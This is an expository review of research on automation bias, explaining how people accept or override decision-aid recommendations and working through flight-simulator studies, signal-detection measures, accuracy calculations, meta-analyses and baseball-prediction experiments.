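# Automation bias when people judge AI recommendations under uncertainty

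## From choosing to judging a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information, including information that contradicts it. It arises when people use decision aids, computer systems that recommend an action or answer but leave the final decision to a person. They suggest diagnoses to doctors and stocks to investors, and flag suspicious bags for luggage screeners. Much of the advice is good but some is wrong, and the person often has to judge it before anyone knows the outcome.

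A doctor enters a patient's details into a decision aid and gets back a ranked list of treatments. The top-ranked treatment is one the doctor has rarely prescribed and would not have thought of. *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, a doctoral dissertation (Solomon, 2015), starts from a case like this. The doctor, who would otherwise only have to choose the best treatment for the patient, must now also judge whether the aid's advice is sound. Medical training helps mostly with choosing a treatment. Judging the advice also requires some idea of how the program works, what data went into it and where it tends to go wrong. A doctor who already knew for certain which treatment was best could easily judge the advice but wouldn't need it.

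If the unfamiliar treatment is the best one and the doctor chooses something familiar instead, the patient gets no benefit from the program's advice. Rejecting correct recommendations is under-reliance. If the treatment is a poor choice, a doctor who ignores it does no harm, but one who gives up a better plan for it harms the patient. Accepting wrong recommendations is over-reliance. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, and appropriate reliance means accepting the correct recommendations and overriding the wrong ones. Solomon concludes that an aid improves decisions only if its advice is better than what people would have chosen anyway and they follow it. Making an aid more persuasive does harm whenever its advice is bad.

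### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it together in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this work, describes two errors that the bias can produce. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error happens when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

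In one of the experiments, 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

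Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the errors came from having the aid rather than from the difficulty of the events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. This result has no comparison group because students without the aid received no instructions from it.

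Excessive trust in the aid does not seem to explain this. The students guessed afterwards that its instructions had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed the aid even though they underrated it, which is a good reason to measure what people do with advice separately from how much they say they trust it. Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because it helped them with the ordinary ones. Automation bias can therefore be strong even in a group that the aid makes more accurate overall.

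### Who has to judge the advice

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, held that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Their model divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and their proposed scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic. In the doctor's case, the program might pull test results from the patient's record (acquisition), estimate each treatment's chance of success (analysis) and rank the treatments (part of selection). The doctor makes the final selection, and a nurse carries it out.

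Solomon objects that the model has no clear place for judging the ranking. Judging involves some analysis of information, but it differs from the analysis stage because designers cannot hand it over to the machine as long as a person makes the choice. Whoever selects the action must evaluate the recommendation, and it would make no sense for a system to recommend treatments to a doctor if the system were going to pick one itself. Solomon therefore treats evaluation as a distinct stage, between analysis and selection, in any system where a person has the final say. Adding a second program to vet the first would not remove this stage, because the doctor would then have to judge the second program's verdict.

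Solomon considers the objection that a recommendation is just another piece of evidence, like a blood test, and that weighing it is ordinary analysis. Solomon replies that people in the dissertation's experiments tended to follow recommendations, whose quality strongly affected the quality of their decisions. This is fairly weak evidence that judging a recommendation is a separate stage, since people also rely on blood tests. Stronger evidence would show that skill at the task does not predict skill at judging advice. Solomon cites a 2014 experiment by Introne and Iandoli in which people's performance with an aid was unrelated to their performance without one.

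Later evidence is more mixed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), covering decisions about skin cancer, fake videos and the truth of news headlines, among others. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people who did well alone also did well with advice. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because people who decide well alone will still do well if they ignore the advice. When Berger and colleagues looked only at how people handled the advice, they found no systematic difference between high and low performers. Deciding well alone and judging advice well are probably separate skills to some degree, whether or not evaluation counts as a distinct stage.

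Solomon's argument about who must do the judging holds either way, and it is directly relevant to human oversight, in which a person is expected to notice and correct an AI system's errors. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Under any such oversight, a person has to evaluate the system's advice, so the oversight works only as well as that person can evaluate it.

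### Good advice and good outcomes

The students in the flight simulator could always look at a gauge, but most people who receive advice have nothing so reliable to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) contrasts tasks where people can check the AI's answer with tasks where they can't. If an AI draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check it by tracing the line, which takes far less effort than solving the maze. If an AI predicts that an offender will commit another crime, highlighting the offender's age or record doesn't let the reader confirm the prediction, because the answer depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

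The outcome that would show whether a recommendation was right may come years later or not at all. A doctor who overrides the aid sees how the patient does on the chosen treatment, but not how the same patient would have done on the recommended one. Solomon notes that checking the accuracy of medical diagnoses is slow, difficult and expensive, so a hospital might never trace poor results back to a flawed aid.

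Even a prompt and clear outcome is weak evidence about whether a single piece of advice was good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one treatment cures 80% of patients like this one and another cures 60%, and that good advice means recommending the first. Most patients would recover even after poor advice, and one in five would not recover after good advice. Suppose also that the doctor thinks the recommended treatment is equally likely to be either one. If the patient recovers, the chance that the advice was good rises from 50% to 57%, which is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6). If the patient does not recover, it falls to 33%. The doctor would need to see the outcomes of many similar patients to tell whether the advice was good.

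A recommendation can be good on the evidence, meaning it was the most promising option given what anyone could have known at the time, or good by outcome, meaning things went well. Fok and Weld apply a similar distinction to the person who takes the advice. Under what they call outcome-graded reliance, accepting advice is appropriate if the advice proves correct. They object to this standard with the example of two loan applications that are identical in every entry. The AI calls both borrowers unlikely to default, and one of them defaults. Judged by outcome, the loan officer was right to accept the advice in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart.

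They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting the AI's answer is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If people get 60% of answers right on a task and the AI gets 99.999%, an unsure person should take the AI's answer, and that decision is still right even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

That seems the fairer way to grade a person, but it depends on what the expectation is based on. If it is based only on the aid's track record, the person accepts everything from a strong aid and nothing from a weak one. Fok and Weld point out that this policy can never make the person and AI together more accurate than the better of the two alone. To do better, the person needs information about the case at hand that helps separate the aid's good advice from its bad advice. Experienced photographers, for example, override automatic exposure in snow because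 they know it goes wrong there. A doctor who knows that an aid hardly ever raises a false alarm might accept its alarms and look harder at its all-clears.

### Why the rate of acceptance is not enough

People can accept an aid's advice about as often as it is right and still judge it poorly. In an invented example, an aid is correct 70% of the time and its user accepts 70% of its recommendations at random. Out of 100 recommendations, the user will on average accept 49 correct ones and 21 wrong ones, and reject 21 correct ones and 9 wrong ones. The user therefore handles 58 properly, while someone who accepted everything would handle 70 properly. Someone who could tell good advice from bad perfectly would also accept 70%, but would handle all 100 properly.

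The person drawing lots lacks discernment, which is how much more readily someone accepts good recommendations than poor ones. Discernment differs from acceptance tendency, which is how readily someone accepts recommendations regardless of their quality.

Experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance have often measured something else. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 of them. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure takes account of whether the AI was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which does take account of this but mixes the person's own skill with their handling of advice. An example from Fok and Weld shows how much accuracy can differ between two people who handle advice equally well. Avery gets 80% of answers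 right alone and Blake gets 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is. With its advice, Avery gets 82% right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake gets 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

Twenty of the 22 experiments asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them revise it. They used this design because agreement with the AI is weak evidence of reliance on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. Researchers therefore look only at disagreements and compute two shares, for which *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gives formulas. Relative reliance on the AI is the share of cases with better advice in which the person switched to it. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person rightly kept their first answer.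 Reporting both avoids rewarding someone who always switches or never does.

### Discernment and acceptance as two numbers

Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966, turns a pair of shares like these into one number for discernment and another for acceptance tendency. It assumes that each recommendation leaves the person with an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations make a better impression on average than incorrect ones, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The person accepts a recommendation when the impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread, and the criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

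Let H be the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means no discernment, and higher values mean more of it. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting and a positive c that the person leans towards rejecting. The person drawing lots has H = F = 0.70, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.52.

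Suppose a hospital redesigns its aid's screen to make the top recommendation more prominent, and the aid is correct 70% of the time both before and after the change. The numbers are again invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (H) | 69% | 84% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (F) | 31% | 50% |
| All recommendations accepted | 58% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
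| Criterion (c) | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Recommendations handled properly | 69% | 74% |

The doctors accept far more advice but are no better at telling good advice from bad. They have lowered their threshold for accepting a recommendation, so they accept more correct ones and more wrong ones. Appropriate reliance, in the last row, still rises because most of the advice was correct. If the aid were right only 40% of the time, the same change would lower appropriate reliance from 69% to 64%. A rise in appropriate reliance therefore doesn't prove that people have become more discerning. In Solomon's experiments, several influences made people more willing to accept both good and poor advice.

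The right threshold depends on how accurate the aid is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The paper counts detecting an error as a hit, whereas the formulas above count accepting correct advice. Swapping the two leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so values of c from different studies can be compared only once we know what each study counted as a hit. The paper also gives a correction for small samples, where someone might accept all ten of ten correct recommendations, making H equal to 1 and Z(H) infinite. Adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total gives 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95, which has a finite Z.

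Uncertainty limits how high d′ can be when researchers score advice by outcome. If a lender's files contain nothing that separates the borrowers who will default from those who will repay, H and F will be about equal however careful the loan officer is. A low d′ alone therefore can't show whether people judged badly or lacked the information to judge well.

Berger and colleagues applied these formulas to their ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. They counted only the cases where the person's own answer differed from the advice, which they had to estimate for some datasets by comparing people who saw advice with people who did not. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right (H = 0.34) and 20% of the cases where it was wrong (F = 0.20), which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. They were slightly able to tell good advice from bad,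 and they strongly favoured their own answers.

That looks like the opposite of the flight simulator, where students followed most of the wrong instructions they received. But the students were busy with a joystick and had formed no answer of their own when an instruction appeared. The figures from the ten datasets cover only cases in which the person already held, or would have held, a different view. Acceptance tendency can evidently be much higher or lower depending on how a task presents its advice.

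## A calculation of when checking advice helps

The harm people do by accepting or rejecting advice too readily depends on how accurate they and the aid are, and on how well they choose which advice to reject. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) used a short calculation with these quantities to conclude that someone who weighs each piece of advice can do worse than both someone who always accepts it and someone who never consults the aid.

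### The 1989 example

Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user knows the aid makes mistakes and so checks each recommendation, but can't tell good advice from bad and in effect accepts half of it at random. After rejecting a recommendation, the user has less time to solve the problem, and accuracy drops to 40%. Out of 100 problems, the user accepts the advice on 50 and gets 35 of them right, then solves 20 of the other 50. The user therefore gets 55% right with the aid, which is less than either the user or the aid would get alone.

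Random rejection and lost time both lower the pair's accuracy. If considering the advice took no time, the user would still be right 60% of the time after a rejection, and the pair would score 65%. That is more accurate than the user alone but less accurate than the aid alone, because random rejection replaces answers that are right 70% of the time with answers that are right less often. The further drop, to below the user's own 60%, comes entirely from the lost time. Lehner and colleagues chose the 40% figure as an illustration and did not measure it. With that figure, a user who accepts advice at random must accept more than two-thirds of it to do better than by ignoring the aid.

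Lehner and colleagues start by assuming that users accept advice at random, so they are no more likely to accept good advice than bad. They argue that nobody should assume users do better than this without strong reasons, because that would mean the weaker problem solver could outperform the stronger one before doing any independent work on the problem. This argument is too strong, because spotting a wrong answer can be much easier than finding the right one, as with the maze. They then work out what happens when the user has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

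### How discerning the user has to be

Let p be the aid's accuracy, a₁ the share of right advice that the user accepts, a₀ the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, and r the user's accuracy after rejecting advice. The accuracy of the pair is then

P = p·a₁ + r·[p(1 − a₁) + (1 − p)(1 − a₀)]

The first term covers correct advice that the user accepts. The expression in square brackets is the share of all advice that the user rejects, and r is the fraction of those problems that the user solves.

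Lehner and colleagues try a user who accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.4, the user and the aid together score about 66%. Lehner and colleagues say this more than makes up for the downside of evaluating the advice. That is true compared with the user's unaided 60%, but the user would get 70% by accepting all the advice. In another of their examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, and the user accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Together they score 68%, which is better than either would score alone.

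The difference between these cases comes down to what rejection gains and loses. Rejecting wrong advice gains a right answer whenever the user then solves the problem, which happens in (1 − p)(1 − a₀)r of all cases. Rejecting right advice loses a right answer whenever the user then fails, which happens in p(1 − a₁)(1 − r) of them. The pair beats the aid alone only if the gains exceed the losses, or

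(1 − a₀)/(1 − a₁) > [p/(1 − p)]·[(1 − r)/r]

The left side is how many times more often the user rejects wrong advice than right advice. The table shows how large that ratio has to be for checking to help.

| Aid's accuracy (p) | Ratio to exceed if r = 0.4 | Ratio to exceed if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 12.7 |

The more accurate the aid, therefore, the better a user must be at telling right advice from wrong for checking to help. Take a user who catches 70% of the wrong advice and is right 40% of the time after a rejection. With the 70% aid, this user can reject up to 20% of the right advice without lowering accuracy. With the 95% aid, the limit is about 2.5%, because more of the advice is right and there are fewer errors to catch. The user in the earlier example, who rejects 30% of the right advice, would reduce accuracy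 with the 95% aid to 79%.

The user could also meet the condition by rejecting less advice. Under the signal detection model, someone with the same sensitivity (d′) but a more lenient criterion (c) might accept 95% of the right advice and 72% of the wrong advice. The ratio rises from 2.3 to about 5.5, and with the 70% aid the pair now scores 71%. This user rejects only the advice that looks worst, and those rejections are usually justified. The gain over the aid alone is one percentage point, so a larger gain would require improving the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

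Lehner and colleagues suggest doing that by teaching users how the aid works, or by having the aid flag cases where it is missing data. They cite a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a basic understanding of an expert system greatly improved people's performance with it. Users can also benefit from knowing their own limits. In one version of the calculation, the user decides before seeing any advice whether to solve the problem alone or hand it to the aid, and predicts their own success correctly 70% of the time. If that decision takes no time and the user's errors are independent of the aid's, the pair scores 74%. A user who judged the aid's advice equally well, and lost no time doing so, would also score 74%.

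### When the user and the aid know the same things

The calculation so far assumes that the user is equally likely to solve a problem whether the rejected advice was right or wrong. This is often false, since a doctor and a medical aid may have learned from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard. If a user who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 70% of the time err independently, at least one of them is right in 88% of cases (1 − 0.4 × 0.3), which is the highest accuracy that perfect judgment of the advice could achieve. If the user can solve only problems that the aid also solves, the maximum is 70%. Catching the aid's errors then doesn't improve accuracy, because the user has no right answer to replace them with.

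Lehner and colleagues work out this extreme case for a user who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. The user is right 86% of the time (0.6/0.7) after rejecting right advice and never right after rejecting wrong advice, so the pair scores 67%. They compare this with the earlier result, which they now give as 68% although the formula yields 66%, and conclude that shared knowledge makes little difference. But the earlier result used r = 0.4, while the new one uses the user's full 60% accuracy. With r = 0.6 in both cases, the independent pair scores 74%. Shared knowledge therefore lowers the pair's score by seven percentage points, from above the aid's own accuracy to below it. This adds support to their doubt about designing aids to imitate human experts.

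When people don't notice that they and an AI share information, they can also count it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though the two share some information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and that a positive test is four times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result raises the chance to 50%. If the AI's warning only reflects that same result but the doctor counts it as new evidence, the doctor arrives at 80%, although the chance is still 50%.

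In this model, the effect of advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With a great deal of overlap, the best option is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone. At every level of overlap, if the person keeps double-counting the shared information, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better deciding alone. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly could never be worse off for seeing informative advice, so the harm comes from how people use it.

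### When a person and an aid disagree

Many decisions have only two options, such as granting or refusing a loan. Rejecting the advice then means choosing the other option, which is right whenever the advice was wrong. The ratio the user has to exceed simplifies to p/(1 − p), which is 2.3 for a 70% aid and 19 for a 95% aid. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that this also limits how often a person can usefully override. Out of 100 recommendations from a 70% aid, 30 are wrong. A person who overrides exactly those 30 scores 100%, but every further override replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and after 60 overrides the score is back to 70%. Anyone who accepts less than 40% of this aid's advice will therefore do worse than the aid. For a 90% aid, the minimum is 80%.

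Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an aid is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both judge the same 100 cases, and each case has two possible answers. Both are right in 42 cases and both are wrong in 12. Only the aid is right in 28, and only the person is right in 18, so the aid is right in 61% of the 46 cases where they disagree. If the person knows only these averages, the best policy is to side with the aid in every disagreement. The pair is then right 70% of the time, the same as the aid alone.

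The person improves the pair's score only if they are more confident in the cases where they are more often right. Suppose the person's 60% average comes from being right 90% of the time in a quarter of cases and 50% of the time in the rest. If they override the aid only in the first group, the pair's score rises to 75%. The person should override the aid when their own chance of being right exceeds the aid's. With a 95% aid, this person should never override, because even in their best cases they are right only 90% of the time.

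The figures Berger and colleagues report from their ten datasets are close to this example. People and AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of them, or 62%. Siding with the AI every time would have given 21 right answers. With the acceptance rates given earlier, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, people got between 17 and 18. To improve on the AI, they needed to reject wrong advice more than 1.6 times as often as right advice, but they rejected it only 1.2 times as often.

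How common a condition is should affect a person's confidence in an AI's diagnosis. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that over-reliance is often a failure to take this into account. Say an aid flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If half the patients in a clinic have the disease, a flagged patient has a 90% probability of having it. If only 5% have it, the probability is 32%. A doctor who knows which clinic the patient comes from can therefore judge the same alarm differently. But if the aid has already allowed for how common the disease is in that clinic, the doctor would be counting it twice.

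Even well-judged confidence does not guarantee an improvement. A person is calibrated if, among the cases where they say they are 90% sure, they are right 90% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning the probabilities of two or more calibrated judges into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it practically always follows the same one. The result depends on which cases the judges disagree about. A doctor may be 90% sure in each of 100 cases and right in 90, while the aid disagrees in only ten. If those are the ten the doctor has wrong, the doctor is mistaken every time they override the aid.

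The theorem concerns guarantees and does not show that gains are rare. The gain in the 75% example was possible because the person and the aid erred independently. Peng and colleagues conclude that when independence can't be assumed, someone has to learn from past cases which of the two tends to be right when they disagree. Their one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain. This suggests having the checker override only obvious mistakes.

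### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. It included studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three results. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

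Hedges' g divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. By this measure, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Lehner's discerning user likewise scored 66%, between 60% for an unaided person and 70% for the aid alone.

The average combines two opposite effects. People working with an AI did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They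 classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may partly explain the split, but the split can arise without it. We can see this by applying the acceptance rates from the ten datasets to independent judges making a two-way choice. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 60%, the pair scores just over 70%. If the accuracies are swapped, the pair scores 66%, four points below the AI. The person handles advice the same way in both cases, but sticking to their own answer loses less accuracy when that answer is usually the better one. This explains the direction of the split but not gains as large as the one with the birds, where people must have picked out much of the AI's good advice.

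The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations fell short when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). There was a possible gain on tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 comparisons and was not clearly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself, and excluding unusual experiments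 shrinks it to −0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the two reviews agree despite sharing almost no studies, so the shortfall is unlikely to be limited to older AI systems. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which means the person need not judge a complete answer from the AI.

### What the calculation leaves out

Lehner and colleagues did not claim that their formula covers everything that happens between a user and an aid. For instance, it treats the acceptance rates as fixed, although people can learn where an aid goes wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that the 2024 review looks pessimistic because the experiments gave people so little chance to learn. They checked its 74 studies and found that the typical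 one was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice. Only ten told participants the right answers as they went along.

Human-AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two where people received this feedback (g = 0.12) and to fall short where they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This fits the idea that people need to see outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe. However, the 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and no study tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Many real decisions also provide no prompt feedback, and people who rely on an aid may lose some of the skill that r represents.

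If a hospital or court needs a person to answer for each decision, it cannot let the AI decide alone, however accurate the AI is. The relevant result from the 2024 review is then how much better people did with AI advice than without it. How far they fell short of the AI alone still matters, because it shows how much accuracy is lost through the way people handle the advice.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that an error is ten times as bad when the aid's advice was wrong as when the user rejected right advice, perhaps because the aid's typical mistake is to miss a cancer and the user's is to order an unnecessary scan. The ratio needed to make checking worthwhile is then ten times smaller, falling from 28.5 to 2.85 for a 95% aid and r = 0.4. A checker who catches 70% of the wrong advice could reject nearly a quarter of the right advice and still do more good than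 harm, even though the pair would be right less often than the aid alone.

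## Experiments with baseball predictions and exercise choices

Lehner and colleagues took as given how often a user accepts right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Solomon ran three experiments to find out what changes those rates. In each, people used a decision aid whose quality Solomon knew, and Solomon varied something other than the advice, such as whether users thought they had adjusted the program.

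### A baseball forecaster with dummy controls

The first experiment had 168 participants, whom Solomon recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and screened with a quiz on the rules of baseball. They predicted the scores of 12 professional games that had already been played. For each game they saw detailed statistics on the two teams but not the teams' names, so nobody could look up or remember the result. An aid, supposedly a statistical simulator, then suggested a final score, and participants entered their own prediction.

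Participants earned 20 points for a perfect prediction. They lost 10 points for naming the wrong winner and one point for each run by which they missed either team's total. For example, if a participant predicted that the home team would win 6–4 and the away team won 5–3, the prediction was off by three runs for the home team and one for the away team, so it earned 6 points. Points counted towards a cash bonus.

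Solomon fixed all the advice in advance. For eight games, the aid gave the exact final score, worth 20 points. For the other four, it gave the wrong winner and a score worth 5 points. Participants knew that its predictions averaged 15 points and varied a lot in quality. They didn't see their own scores until the study ended, so they couldn't use the results to learn which advice to distrust.

Before each recommendation, 49 participants chose one to five statistics, such as home runs or batting average, for the simulator to emphasise. Their choices did not affect the advice. The other 119 saw the same screen with the settings already filled in and the buttons disabled, and they knew earlier users had chosen those settings.

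In an experiment that Solomon ran in 2014, people who could not customise the aid got predetermined settings. They might have rejected its advice because they disliked the settings, rather than because they had not chosen them. This time Solomon solved that problem by testing the customisers first, then giving each later participant the settings of the customiser with the most similar views. Everyone had rated how much each of 27 statistics would help a computer to predict games. Solomon treated each person's ratings as a list of 27 numbers and measured the similarity between two lists as the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical lists, and it averaged 0.983 for matched pairs.

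That sounds closer than it is, because lists of positive numbers always look fairly alike by this measure. Two people answering at random on a five-point scale would score about 0.82. Customisers rated their settings only 0.17 points higher on the five-point scale than the others rated theirs, which is better evidence that the matching worked. Testing one group after the other also meant that the option to customise was not randomly assigned, but Solomon found no notable differences between the groups beforehand.

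### More acceptance without more discernment

Participants picked the same winner as the aid 77% of the time, and the aid was right 67% of the time. Solomon considers this a reasonable match but points out that it doesn't show whether people followed the aid when it was right.

Solomon fitted a logistic regression to estimate how various factors change the odds of accepting advice (the number of acceptances per rejection). Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. The coefficient for poor advice was −1.633, so the odds of accepting it were about a fifth of those for good advice (e^−1.633 ≈ 0.20). The coefficient for customising was 0.507, so customisers' odds of accepting advice were about 1.66 times other people's.

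Odds are hard to picture, so this table uses an example in which people who did not customise accepted 85% of the good advice. The other figures are calculated from that rate and the regression.

| | Did not customise | Customised |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 90% |
| Poor advice accepted | 53% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.55 | −0.84 |
| Winners picked correctly | 72% | 72% |

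These rates would give an overall agreement of 76%, close to the 77% that Solomon observed, so they are probably close to the true rates. Participants had some ability to tell good advice from poor, and customising made them readier to accept both. The two values of d′ are similar partly because the regression applies the same factor to good and poor advice. But in the raw decisions, too, customisers accepted poor advice more often and rejected good advice less often than the others did. Overall, customising raised agreement by about seven percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13).

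Despite the extra acceptance, total points did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.52). Over 12 games, the customisers in the table accept about 0.4 more good recommendations and 0.5 more poor ones, so the effects nearly cancel out. At these rates, customising would help people pick more winners only if the aid were right more than about 70% of the time.

Solomon had expected customisers to accept more advice because they would think they had improved the simulator, but the two groups gave practically the same estimates when asked, just before seeing each prediction, how well it would do. Afterwards, customisers reported feeling more in control (by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale) and said the simulator had mattered more to their decisions, but they did not rate it as more accurate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, cites other research in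 which people relied more on a system without trusting it more.

The cause of the extra acceptance is unclear. Solomon suggests that people may value advice more after working to produce it, or may be too tired by then to check it. Alternatively, the comparison group may have been wary of settings chosen by strangers, in which case it was unusually cautious and the customisers were behaving normally. A group whose simulator had no visible settings would have helped to separate these explanations.

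### Favourites, underdogs and perfect scores

Solomon chose the games with a statistical model that estimated each team's chance of winning from winning percentage, batting average, starting pitcher and home advantage. The favourites' chances ranged from under 60% to over 80%, and normally only eight or nine of 12 such favourites would win. Solomon used only games that the favourite had won, so good advice always backed the favourite and poor advice always backed the underdog.

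Participants could have named nearly every winner by ignoring the aid and picking the team with the better statistics. They could also have caught most of the poor advice by comparing the aid's choice with the statistics, at least when the teams were not evenly matched. They may therefore have accepted poor advice less often mainly because they could read a table of statistics. In real forecasting, underdogs sometimes win, and a forecaster who correctly backs one will look wrong to anyone going by the statistics. Participants would probably have been worse at telling good advice from poor if the games had included the usual number of upsets.

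Their acceptance of poor advice is more striking for the same reason. Like the students with their gauges in the flight simulator, they had contrary evidence in front of them, yet they followed the poor advice more than half the time, by the estimate above. However, they did not know that the favourite had won every game, so backing an underdog on the simulator's advice was not obviously unreasonable.

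The good advice was unrealistic too, because no forecaster could give the exact score of eight games out of 12. Participants who agreed with the aid about the winner of those games lost points if they changed the score. Participants averaged 14.9 points a game, slightly less than the 15 they would have earned by copying the aid, even though they probably picked more winners than the aid. Someone who copied the aid whenever it backed the favourite, and otherwise backed the favourite with a score that was off by a total of six runs, would have averaged 18.

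Solomon also reports a consistency bias, a tendency to accept advice that seems to fit an aid's settings. If the simulator emphasised home runs and pitching, for example, people were more likely to accept a recommendation of the team that was better at both. The odds of acceptance were about four times as high (e^1.408) when the recommended team was stronger in all the emphasised statistics as when it was stronger in none. In 2014 Solomon had attributed this to people choosing settings that fitted a hunch and then taking the advice as confirmation. But the effect was about the same among people who could not choose their settings, which counts against that explanation.

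It is doubtful that this is a bias. The emphasised statistics were real, and a team that leads in all of them is usually stronger. The regression controlled for whether the advice was good but not for how one-sided the game was, so people who agreed more with consistent advice may have been following the evidence.

### Telling people what to expect

In the first experiment, people who expected more of the aid also accepted more of its advice, whether good or poor. Some other trait, such as a general faith in computers, could have caused both the higher expectations and the greater acceptance. Solomon could not randomly assign people's expectations, but could randomly assign information that would raise or lower them.

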